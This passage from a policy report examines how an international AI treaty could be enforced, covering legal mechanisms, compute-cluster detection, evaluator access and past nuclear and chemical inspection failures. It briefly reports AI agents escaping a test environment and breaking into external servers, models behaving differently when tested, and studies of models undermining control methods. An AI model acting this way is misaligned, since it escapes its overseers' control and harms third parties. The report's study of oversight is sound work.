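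The obstacle is that any of the Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a decision, which also needs nine of the fifteen votes. The Charter requires a state that is party to a dispute to abstain when the Council is recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it acts under Chapter VII. The United States or China could therefore veto a measure against one of its own companies. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists three Council meetings on AI between July 2023 and April 2025, none of which included a vote.

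The General Assembly, where every UN member has one vote and none has a veto, can only make recommendations to states on such matters. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) points out that the Assembly's first resolution on regulating AI, in March 2024, was not binding.

### National laws in parallel

Countries can also pass similar laws without setting up an agency. Existing police, courts and prisons can then enforce each law from the first day. Pearce, in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, considers the European Union's AI Act the closest existing model for a treaty that puts duties on developers, since it bans certain AI systems and provides for fines of €35 million. Individual US states have also begun to legislate. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, notes that California and the EU both require frontier developers to publish their risk management plans, and that a similar New York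 law takes effect in 2027.

However, any legislature can repeal its law, and the laws may differ from the start. Pearce describes a "Lax AI Regulation Loophole", in which a company does forbidden work in a permissive country and profits from the result in a strict one. No single regulator can investigate everything a company does around the world, so Pearce argues that some international oversight is necessary. The certification scheme that Trager and colleagues propose would address the loophole by closing markets to the permissive country.

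National law is needed even when the rule comes from a treaty or the Security Council. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) concludes that duties on the makers and operators of AI would almost inevitably have to go through national legal systems, because only those systems can enforce such duties.

### How chemical weapons law reaches private companies

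Treaties bind states, but private companies build most frontier AI, and international law does not normally treat a company's actions as those of its government. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, had to address a similar problem, because ordinary chemical companies make substances that can also be used in weapons.

The Chemical Weapons Convention reaches people and companies through national law. Under Article VII, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article VII National Implementation Measures*, each member state must forbid everyone on its territory, companies included, to do what the Convention forbids to states. It must make this part of its penal law and apply that law to its own citizens abroad. A model law circulated by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does this with a simple change of wording, turning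 the states' promise never to develop or stockpile chemical weapons into a rule that "No person shall" do so. National law must also forbid anyone to assist or encourage a breach.

Each state also sets up a National Authority to deal with the OPCW, which carries out the Convention's inspections. India's implementing bill, as Indian Kanoon records it, requires people whose activities are relevant to the Convention to register. The National Authority collects their data, checks that their declarations are accurate and coordinates the inspectors' visits. The OPCW can thus enter a private plant because the state has a legal duty to give it access and the company has a legal duty to the state to allow it.

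This works only where a country has passed the laws. In 2025, the OPCW reported that 166 of the Convention's 193 members had done so, but only 130 of these had covered all the basic measures. The remaining 27 members had no such law or had not sent in the information. About a third of members had a gap in their laws or reporting, 28 years after the Convention came into force. An AI treaty could still work despite gaps in countries with few advanced chips, but one gap in a country with large data centres might defeat it.

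The OPCW has authority only over chemicals. In March 2026 it published *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by a group of its scientific advisers. According to Sofi, the agency is concerned that AI tools could make harmful chemicals easier to design, and it wants AI companies to work with it. But it cannot make a company in San Francisco hand over tests of whether a model can help someone produce a nerve agent. It also cannot demand the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to get dangerous answers out of a model, or require the company to consult it before a release.

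National laws implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention require companies to declare certain chemicals and admit inspectors to the plants that handle them, but these duties don't cover tests of language models. An employee who knowingly helped a customer make a weapon could face prosecution under national law, but that would not entitle the OPCW to see the company's tests. To give it that right, states would have to change the Convention or pass laws that require disclosure. Sofi wants a legal duty to submit evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to an outside body with the expertise to assess them.

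An AI treaty would have to specify what companies must show inspectors. MIRI's proposed treaty, for example, lists training code and data. The If Anyone Builds It draft would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to be kept in a monitored facility. The draft's commentary suggests that the US government could take the chips under its constitutional power to seize private property for public purposes, as long as it paid compensation.

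### The criminal court comparison

Pearce argues that lawyers designing an AI treaty have relied too much on arms control as a model, and points to the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Pearce calls the ICC the leading example of an international body that enforces duties on people rather than states, and thinks an AI agency could borrow three of its features.

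The most obvious advantage of basing an AI court on the International Criminal Court (ICC) is that the ICC prosecutes individuals. An executive cannot treat a prison sentence as a business expense, as a company can with a fine. Pearce concedes that the ICC tries only people, while the main offender in an AI case would probably be a company. If a court jailed a chief executive, the company could appoint another and keep its AI model. An AI court would therefore need power over companies too, and the ICC offers no precedent for that.

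Another feature is complementarity, the rule that the court acts only where states do not genuinely investigate or prosecute a case themselves. This suits AI fairly well. Countries with capable regulators would handle their own companies, which would also keep technical secrets at home, and the international body would step in if a government ignored an offence. But complementarity takes time, because the court has to decide whether the national authorities are serious. The delay matters more when a company is three weeks into a training run than when a court is judging a past massacre. Prosecution can deter later offenders, but an agency that wants to prevent the first dangerous model also needs the power to stop work quickly.

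The third is cooperation. The ICC has no police force, so it depends on states to arrest suspects and collect evidence. Part 9 of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, sets out in detail what members must do to help. Pearce recommends it as a model because an AI offence might involve a company in one country, staff in another and a data centre in a third. An agency that could not compel help from all of them might achieve nothing.

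The recent history of the International Criminal Court shows how much a court's legal authority depends on powerful states. The court has 125 members, but neither the United States nor China, where most frontier developers are based, is among them. Its treaty lets it try a citizen of a non-member for a crime committed on a member's territory, a power the United States disputes. The United States had already sanctioned individual elected officials of the court. In October 2026, it sanctioned the whole institution over that dispute, according to van den Berg (2026) in *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions*. Anderson (2026), in *US sanctions*, describes the court as in "survival mode". Its members had to hold their annual meeting in The Hague instead of New York, partly because the court's president was under American sanctions, according to Jimenez Martinez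 (2026) in *Governing Under Siege*. An AI court that claimed power over American engineers abroad could expect similar treatment.

Pearce admits that governments are unlikely to put AI development under an international criminal court, and presents the ICC as a source of lessons. Its most useful lesson is how to divide cases between national and international authorities. The chemical weapons system already makes individuals liable in national courts, including for what they do abroad. An international court would add most where a government refused to prosecute, but that government would also be the least willing to hand over the suspect.

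### What would the offence be?

Legislators would have to define a crime that developers can recognise in advance and prosecutors can prove. They could base the definition on the size of the training run, on what the finished model can do, or on how people behave.

A rule about size is the easiest to state. The If Anyone Builds It draft compares its ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP with a 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Proof would come mainly from records of which chips ran and for how long. The limit of sixteen unmonitored H100s supports the rule, because that many chips perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where reporting begins, and about two years to reach the ban. The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying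 to build superintelligence. This would spare prosecutors from having to prove intent, which is the hardest part, but a defendant could fairly object to the presumption.

A developer can evade such a rule by getting more capability from each operation, so MIRI would also restrict research on training methods. Developers can also start from an existing model. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. The draft therefore sets a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of older models. Methods that leave the weights unchanged, such as better prompts, do not count as training.

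A rule about capability would target the danger directly. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The idea is clear enough, but nobody could safely demonstrate in court that a model meets the definition. Legislators could choose narrower tests, such as whether a model can help to make a biological weapon. But as the draft's commentary acknowledges, nobody can predict with confidence what a model will be able to do before training it, so a developer might commit the crime with no way of knowing beforehand. Test results also depend on the tester's skill, and a new way of prompting can make an old model perform much better. A lawful model could therefore become unlawful with no change to its weights, and a company could stay within the law by testing less thoroughly.

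Courts have the most experience with rules about conduct. Gibson's agents arrest Case for this kind of crime, conspiracy to augment an AI system. Real offences might include hiding a training run, lying to an inspector, or moving chips out of a monitored building. Chesterman proposes that states prevent anyone from deploying an AI system that investigators cannot trace to an owner, operator or manufacturer. He thinks a register of every system would be unworkable, but that each system could carry a digital signature that nobody is allowed to remove.

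Prosecutors would prove these offences with messages, logs and witnesses, as they already do for other crimes. In a large company, though, knowledge may be spread across so many people that no individual clearly had a guilty mind. The greater weakness of these offences is that a company can report everything honestly and still build something dangerous.

A workable law would probably combine all three. Exceeding a size limit or concealing work would be a crime, and capability tests would help the agency set the limit. The draft takes roughly this approach, since its agency would test permitted models to see whether the thresholds needed to change. Most defendants would then face charges over an unauthorised or hidden run, whether or not the model was dangerous.

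### Why the AI system is not the defendant

In the novel, the Turing agents want to put Wintermute itself on trial. Current law would not allow this because courts try only persons, which in law means human beings and organisations such as companies that can own property, sign contracts and answer charges. An AI system is neither, and the law treats its weights and software as things that somebody owns or controls, and the chips they run on as ordinary property.

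Punishing an AI system would make little sense. It has no money of its own to pay a fine, and prison means nothing for a file that exists in several copies. A court can instead order the owner to switch the system off or delete its weights, and police can seize the hardware. These measures also need a legal basis, but the authorities do not have to show that the system intended harm.

A prosecutor would therefore look to charge the people or companies that trained the system, ran it, or failed to take the precautions the law required. Chesterman argues that a state is also responsible for AI systems that its own agencies or contractors use, even if a system goes beyond its intended limits. The state is responsible for a private company's system only if it failed in a duty of its own, such as the duty to take reasonable care.

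This arrangement depends on finding someone connected to the system, which is why Chesterman wants every system to be traceable. He expects some developers to get around the requirement, and he expects that identifying those responsible for a rogue AI will be difficult, perhaps impossible. If investigators can't identify anyone, the authorities can still seize or switch off the machines where they find the system, but only if a country's law gives them power over those machines.

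## How would it find out that a rule had been broken?

A banned training run looks much like any other work in a data centre, so an agency would have to combine several kinds of indirect evidence to detect one. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitor runs above 10²² FLOP, and set a limit of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities. It includes a detailed plan for enforcing these rules.

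### What a hidden cluster could do

The limit of 16 chips is meant to make secret training too slow to be worth doing. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on the 16-bit numbers that developers commonly use in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a developer might get 40% of that speed. Sixteen chips then perform

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

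At this rate, they need about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days, to reach 10²² FLOP. Reaching 10²⁴ takes a hundred times as long, about five years. MIRI's estimates are shorter, at a week and two years, because they assume 50% utilisation and less precise 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process twice as fast.

The table applies the slower assumptions to larger clusters. Its last column gives MIRI's judgement of how hard these clusters would be for governments to find.

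| H100 chips | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Difficulty of finding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | Likely to be challenging |
| 100 | 3 days | 9 to 10 months | Perhaps quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 1 month | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | Easy |

The cluster of 1,000 chips is the most worrying. It could finish a banned run in a month, and MIRI does not know whether governments could find it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so 1,000 would cost roughly $31 million, which many companies could afford.

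A developer could also spread the chips across several sites. Ten groups of 16 chips could do in six months what one group does in five years, if they could train a model together over the internet. The treaty would count them as a single cluster if they shared a building, had fast links between them or worked on the same task over a network. That would make the arrangement illegal, but an inspector would still have to discover that the ten groups were connected.

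### Finding the chips

Governments would start with sales records. Each state would have 120 days to locate its large clusters and give the agency a register of every chip's type, location and, where possible, serial number. The state would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved a chip. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction, since an owner could otherwise report working chips as scrap and keep using them. To find unregistered chips, the authorities could search distributors' accounts and interview the technicians who build data centres.

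New chips are easier to track because few factories make them or the special memory they need. Inspectors could watch these factories and track each chip through testing and assembly until somebody installed it in a monitored facility.

Sales records are less reliable for chips that changed hands before the register existed, and smugglers do not keep accurate records. China is also developing its own chip supply chain. Some people object that old chips will hardly matter because new ones will soon outnumber them. MIRI replies that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total. It also rejects voluntary registration, because China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

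Electricity use can reveal a large site that is missing from the register. MIRI thinks intelligence services can probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100 chips from signs such as their size and power draw. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, and perhaps twice that once servers and cooling are included. On this rough estimate, a site with 10,000 chips needs about 14 megawatts, enough to stand out as a major new customer of the local utility. A site with 1,000 needs about 1.4 megawatts and could pass for a factory. A site with 16 needs around 22 kilowatts, which a small workshop might use. The agency also cannot tell from power use alone whether a site is training AI or doing other computing.

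If officials suspected a site, they could ask for a challenge inspection. The host and the state that made the complaint would both have to accept the members of the inspection team. The host would have 24 hours before it had to let the team in. In that time, staff could delete a model's weights and logs, but moving a thousand chips past the officials watching the site would be much harder.

### Checking what the chips are doing

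Inspectors at a monitored facility know where the chips are but need to find out whether anyone is using them to train a new model or to run an existing one. The treaty would allow inspectors to stay on site and use cameras and instruments that measure power, heat and network traffic. The facility's operator would declare what each chip was doing, and the agency could then rerun some of the declared work and compare the results.

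Slow network cables could also prevent training. When thousands of chips train one model, they must constantly exchange corrections to its weights, whereas running a finished model requires much less communication. With the methods of 2025, chips with slow connections could answer users' questions but could not train a large model efficiently. The difference is less clear in reinforcement learning, where a model produces many answers and the developer adjusts its weights according to their scores. Producing the answers looks very similar to ordinary use and can take up much of the computing time.

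Military and intelligence data centres are a larger gap. Governments would resist letting foreign inspectors into them, so the treaty allows less physical access and more automated checks at sensitive sites. But a government that wanted to break the agreement would probably do it at one of these sites.

People could also use permitted models to do forbidden research. When MIRI published the draft in 2025, it thought existing models did not obviously seem capable of speeding up the development of superintelligence very much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) casts doubt on whether that is still true. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had seen a private version of Anthropic's report and other internal data. It agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of mid-July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found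 it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. If models can do useful AI research, inspectors have to check whether anyone is training a new model and also examine what people ask existing ones to do, and MIRI does not know how hard that would be.

Chip makers could build some checks into the hardware. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe tamper-proof caps on the number of operations, chips that need a licence to run, and clusters with a fixed set of chips, but accept that some of these mechanisms are not ready for use. MIRI relies on a 2024 estimate by Aarne and colleagues that versions able to withstand secret tampering by a capable government would take two to five years to develop. Less secure versions might take months. In late 2025, MIRI knew of no significant progress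 since then, so it still expected the secure versions to take two to five years.

MIRI hopes that adding such mechanisms to existing chips would take another year or two if the agency was already tracking those chips. On these figures, reliable remote monitoring would arrive between late 2028 and late 2032. Until then, an agency would need people on site or have to keep the chips switched off. Hardware checks also would not cover an old chip whose owner never registers it or installs the update.

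### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

All of these methods enforce a fixed limit on FLOP, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If the computing power needed falls to a third each year, the rate MIRI cites, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² after about 4.2 years. Sixteen H100s outside any monitored facility could then train a model as capable as one at today's limit in 18 days instead of five years.

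The agency could keep lowering its limits, but they would soon affect ordinary computer users. At the same rate, the number of H100s that people could own without monitoring would have to fall from 16 to about five after a year and one after two and a half years. After 4.2 years, people would have to report any run that reached 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single H100 can do in three days. Home computers would eventually become powerful enough to matter. MIRI doubts that anyone could monitor them all, and thinks it would be wrong to try.

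The rate is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly two- to sixfold a year, based on research from 2024. At those rates, the hundredfold fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² would take between 2.6 and 6.6 years. According to the report, the computing power used to train the largest models has also grown about fivefold a year. A ban on large runs would stop that growth, leaving better methods as a developer's main route to a more capable model.

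An average rate may also mislead when applied to small secret projects. An earlier estimate found that efficiency rose 22,000-fold over ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the gain depends heavily on the size of the run. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, it might be only 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over the same period. This could help an agency, because a developer with few chips might benefit less from new methods. But 10¹⁶ FLOP is a million times smaller than the treaty's reporting threshold, so the result may not apply to runs large enough to concern the agency.

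The same research attributed most of the gain at 2023 scales to the switch from an older design to the transformer, which most language models now use. If progress comes mainly from rare inventions like this, a threshold might work well for years and then fail within months.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that regulators should be able to revise the limits quickly on the advice of an expert panel. The European Commission can already update the thresholds in the EU's AI Act without a full vote in Parliament. The panel would use a broad set of capability tests and change the limit whenever a model reached a given score with less computing power than earlier models needed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures progress similarly, by identifying models that match older ones but took less computing power to train.

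These tests can reveal a better method only after somebody has used it to train a model and let others examine that model. The supervised runs that MIRI's treaty permits would give the agency some warning, but a secret developer would not submit its model for testing.

### Restricting research

MIRI's treaty would restrict research on AI chips and training methods, including ways to spread training across many sites, partly because more efficient chips would use less electricity and make a secret data centre easier to hide. The agency would class each project as Banned or as Controlled, which would let researchers continue under monitoring. States would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal.

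The argument for going this far is that the treaty needs to guard against sudden advances as well as the threefold yearly trend. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2. It also worries that approaches other than today's neural networks might need very few chips, in which case nobody could detect them by looking for data centres.

One objection is that the boundary would be hard to draw. A better way to select training data might improve a medical system and a general chatbot equally well. It might even make models safer, but a rule against more efficient training could still prohibit it. Researchers would have to ask an international body whether their work was allowed, and that body could change the boundary at any time.

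Restrictions on publishing also raise questions about free speech. MIRI points to the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government. In 1979, the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether this kind of secrecy was constitutional. An AI law would probably face a similar challenge, and would cover much more research. Few people knew about nuclear weapons technology when the secrecy began, while textbooks and public code already explain how to train a large model.

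MIRI accepts that much of the knowledge is already public, but argues that most researchers want legal, well-paid work, so ending the funding and publication of banned research would discourage many of them. It also cites the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed not to do certain dangerous DNA experiments. This shows that scientists sometimes accept limits, but the Asilomar guidelines were voluntary, and biology as a whole continued to advance. MIRI's restrictions, by contrast, would aim to stop progress towards more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades.

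### Interviews and intelligence

Inspectors would struggle to detect research that needs only a few people and ordinary computers. MIRI's main idea is to monitor the researchers. It estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to building frontier models. American and Chinese officials could interview these people and track their job changes. They could also place permanent auditors in organisations whose work came close to banned research. The disappearance of a physicist from public life was sometimes a clue to a secret weapons project, and the disappearance of an AI researcher might also be a clue to secret work.

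The number of people to watch rises quickly outside this group. Top AI conferences attract about 70,000 people, and millions more have basic technical knowledge. A researcher's home government could also send someone to observe the interviews. The observer is meant to prevent misconduct by the foreign interviewers, but few people would admit to a secret state project in front of an official from that state.

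Governments would add what they learned from satellites, intercepted messages and spies. The treaty forbids members to interfere with such monitoring or deliberately hide things from it. The agency would have no spies of its own, and the treaty doesn't require any state to collect intelligence. MIRI expects governments to do so anyway, because they would fear a rival's superintelligence.

Intelligence is especially useful against a state that controls everything inspectors see. But the agency would depend on governments with their own interests to supply it. A state might keep quiet to protect a source or exaggerate what it knew to harm a rival. Other members could find the evidence hard to judge, since the state that supplied it might refuse to say where it came from.

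### What outside evaluators can see today

No international inspectors work inside AI companies, but some independent evaluators do, and their experience suggests how much access an agency would need. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the British evaluator Apollo Research, argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late, because a dangerous model might first cause trouble while the company is using it internally. Some risks also depend on the company's safeguards, which an outsider cannot judge from the model alone. Models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. An agency that tested only finished models would have the same problems.

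Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access". *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explained that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some information might help malicious people or competitors. METR would see the private evidence and publish its conclusions. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto their reports.

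Anthropic can still remove information from the reports, as it did in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

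This arrangement may be good enough for readers who trust METR. It would be less useful to a government that wanted to check a rival's compliance, because that government would have to accept the conclusion without seeing much of the evidence. MIRI's treaty avoids this by giving the American and Chinese governments everything the agency learns. But companies would have to show a foreign government the kind of secrets that Anthropic kept out of METR's report.

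OpenAI has taken a narrower approach. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a defined task and can publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people from Apollo will study whether models try to undermine the methods that developers use to control them. Apollo may also publicly describe the limits OpenAI placed on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception.

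Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that outside evaluators would get access similar to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that OpenAI's pilot programme was much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators and noted that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily, but concluded that the programme did not fulfil Altman's promise. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the restrictions might prevent Apollo, an evaluator in the pilot, from reaching a firm conclusion.

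AI companies decide for themselves who gets access and on what terms. An agency would need a legal right of access, and it could not let a company under investigation decide which evidence to leave out of the agency's report.

### Could the agency rely on insiders?

An employee may know about a secret training run that no satellite or sales record would reveal. MIRI's treaty would protect anyone who reported a violation in good faith, along with family members at risk. Members would have to prevent dismissals, threats and prosecutions in response, and confidentiality agreements could not block a report. The treaty would also provide anonymous reporting channels and asylum. MIRI considers payments possible but leaves them out because governments might see them as bribing their citizens to betray their country.

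MIRI hopes that people on a secret project would speak up, partly because they feared superintelligence themselves. Whether anyone does depends heavily on the project's size. Suppose each member has a 1% chance of reporting it and decides independently. The chance that at least one reports it is more than 99% with 500 members, but less than 10% with ten. A government could also choose loyal staff and tell most of them very little. Legal protection would do little to encourage someone who expected to be arrested before reaching the border.

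A dispute at OpenAI shows that some of the difficulties arise even within a private company. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into servers at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate. By the beginning of October, OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

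OpenAI said that the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information and that it had dismissed them for a "breach of trust". In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no details and did not connect the dismissals to METR. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also denied abandoning its commitment to safety.

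Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their version in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that OpenAI was still developing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while the work was under way, and that Korbak had tried to follow them. Korbak said on social media that OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added.

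Wang's case concerned an executive's email account, which she had permission to use for recruiting. According to the letter, she asked the company to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it did not. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported this within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems could still be monitored. The letter says that he had support from senior people at OpenAI and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes the company fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

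Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and the researchers have an interest in defending their conduct. A company must be able to dismiss people who misuse confidential information, and it may have good reasons not to discuss the dismissals in public. But employees who see colleagues lose their jobs after working with outside investigators may become more cautious, even if the dismissals were justified. The three researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their case as a reason to stop working with METR, but in November it chose METR as one of its evaluators.

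MIRI's protections would cover an employee who reported a hidden data centre or a banned training run. It is less clear whether they would cover an engineer's routine conversations with an inspector about how a company's systems work, which may be just as important to an investigation. An AI treaty would therefore need to state what employees may tell inspectors and prevent companies from punishing them for it. Similarly, Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how its staff may work with outside safety organisations.

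## How have existing inspectorates fared, and what happens when a state refuses?

International inspectorates have looked for secret nuclear and chemical weapons programmes for decades, and have sometimes missed them completely. Finding a violation also achieves little unless somebody acts on it. In some cases governments did nothing for years after inspectors found a violation, and in others they imposed penalties but the offender carried on. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studied five security agreements for lessons about AI and described a real or alleged breach of each.

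The inspectorates are small for the work they do. The IAEA, which had 178 member states in 2024, has roughly 280 inspectors and spends about €150 million a year on inspections. The OPCW, with 193 members, has about 500 staff and a budget of around €80 million. At 2025 prices, these two sums together would buy only about 8,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

### Programmes that inspectors missed

During the 1980s, the IAEA inspected the nuclear sites that Iraq had declared and did not discover that Iraq was trying to build a bomb. After the Gulf War, Security Council Resolution 687 gave inspectors far wider access in April 1991. Mayhew (2023) credits these inspections with revealing the nuclear activities that Iraq had failed to declare. According to a training course from PNNL, an American government laboratory, every part of the weapons programme began at Tuwaitha, a research centre south of Baghdad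 that the IAEA already knew about.

The IAEA had the legal authority to look for undeclared material, but in practice it had spent two decades checking what governments declared, one site at a time. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* describes the five-year effort to correct this, which led in 1997 to a stricter type of inspection agreement, the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must declare much more about its nuclear industry and open many more places to inspectors.

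States don't have to accept it, though. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counted 138 states that had put it into practice by December 2021. North Korea never signed, and Iran stopped applying it in February 2021. An AI agency could repeat either mistake by inspecting only the data centres on its register or by making its stricter inspections optional.

In 2002, an opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed nuclear work that Iran had hidden from the IAEA. Defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which breached the Biological Weapons Convention. That convention has no inspectors. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected one proposal for checking compliance because it might reveal companies' secrets. AI companies would probably raise the same objection.

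### Violations that governments left alone

North Korea joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, their analysis suggested within months that the country had more plutonium than it had declared, and it refused to let them visit two sites that seemed to store nuclear waste. In April 1993, the IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which called on it to comply but imposed no penalty. In June 1994, the board used one of the few penalties it controls and suspended all technical aid except medical projects. North Korea left the IAEA three days later.

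That October, a deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium programme in return for new power reactors and fuel oil. It broke down in 2002, when the United States said North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme. In December, North Korea began to cut the IAEA's seals and disable its cameras, and then expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003. The board reported the case to the Security Council again, and the Council expressed "concern" in April. On 9 October 2006, North Korea reportedly tested a nuclear weapon. The Council imposed sanctions five days later, more than 13 years after the board first reported the case.

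Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction. More attacks followed, and a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government for several, including a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed the renewal of the investigation's mandate.

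The OPCW's members responded by giving the agency its own power to name the attackers, and in April 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. These measures caused the government little hardship. Syria offered full cooperation only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

Any OPCW member can also request a challenge inspection of a site in another member state at about 12 hours' notice, and the host has no right to refuse. No member is known to have requested one since the Convention came into force in 1997. A government that requests one may have to reveal some of its intelligence, will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing, and may face a demand for an inspection in return.

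New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, handled this better by giving each side up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, so a visit did not imply an accusation. An AI treaty could likewise require a minimum number of surprise visits to large data centres each year, whether or not anyone suspected a violation.

### Penalties that did not stop the violation

Once the Security Council did act against North Korea, it went on to build what CSIS's *Russia's Veto* (2024) calls the most robust sanctions regime in history. North Korea has nevertheless tested several more weapons. It let inspectors return in 2007 but ended all cooperation in 2009. The IAEA now monitors the nuclear programme from outside, and it still detects activity reasonably well, but this has not slowed the programme. In September 2026, the agency reported a new enrichment plant at the Yongbyon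 nuclear complex with room for up to 28 cascades, which are groups of linked centrifuges. It relied on satellite images and open sources, including photographs from North Korean state media, according to Reuters' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026). Two months later, AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026) reported an extension to the original plant.

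Sanctions had more effect on Iran. The Security Council first imposed them in December 2006, more than four years after the opposition group's revelations. In 2015, Iran agreed to limit its programme and admit inspectors, and other governments agreed to lift sanctions. But the United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, even though the IAEA had verified that Iran was complying. Iran then gradually stopped complying. Penalties are unlikely to influence a government that expects to face them whatever it does.

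The inspections have since largely collapsed. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined the attack. In November 2026, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran has not let inspectors return to any bombed site, and in the most recent quarter they visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station.

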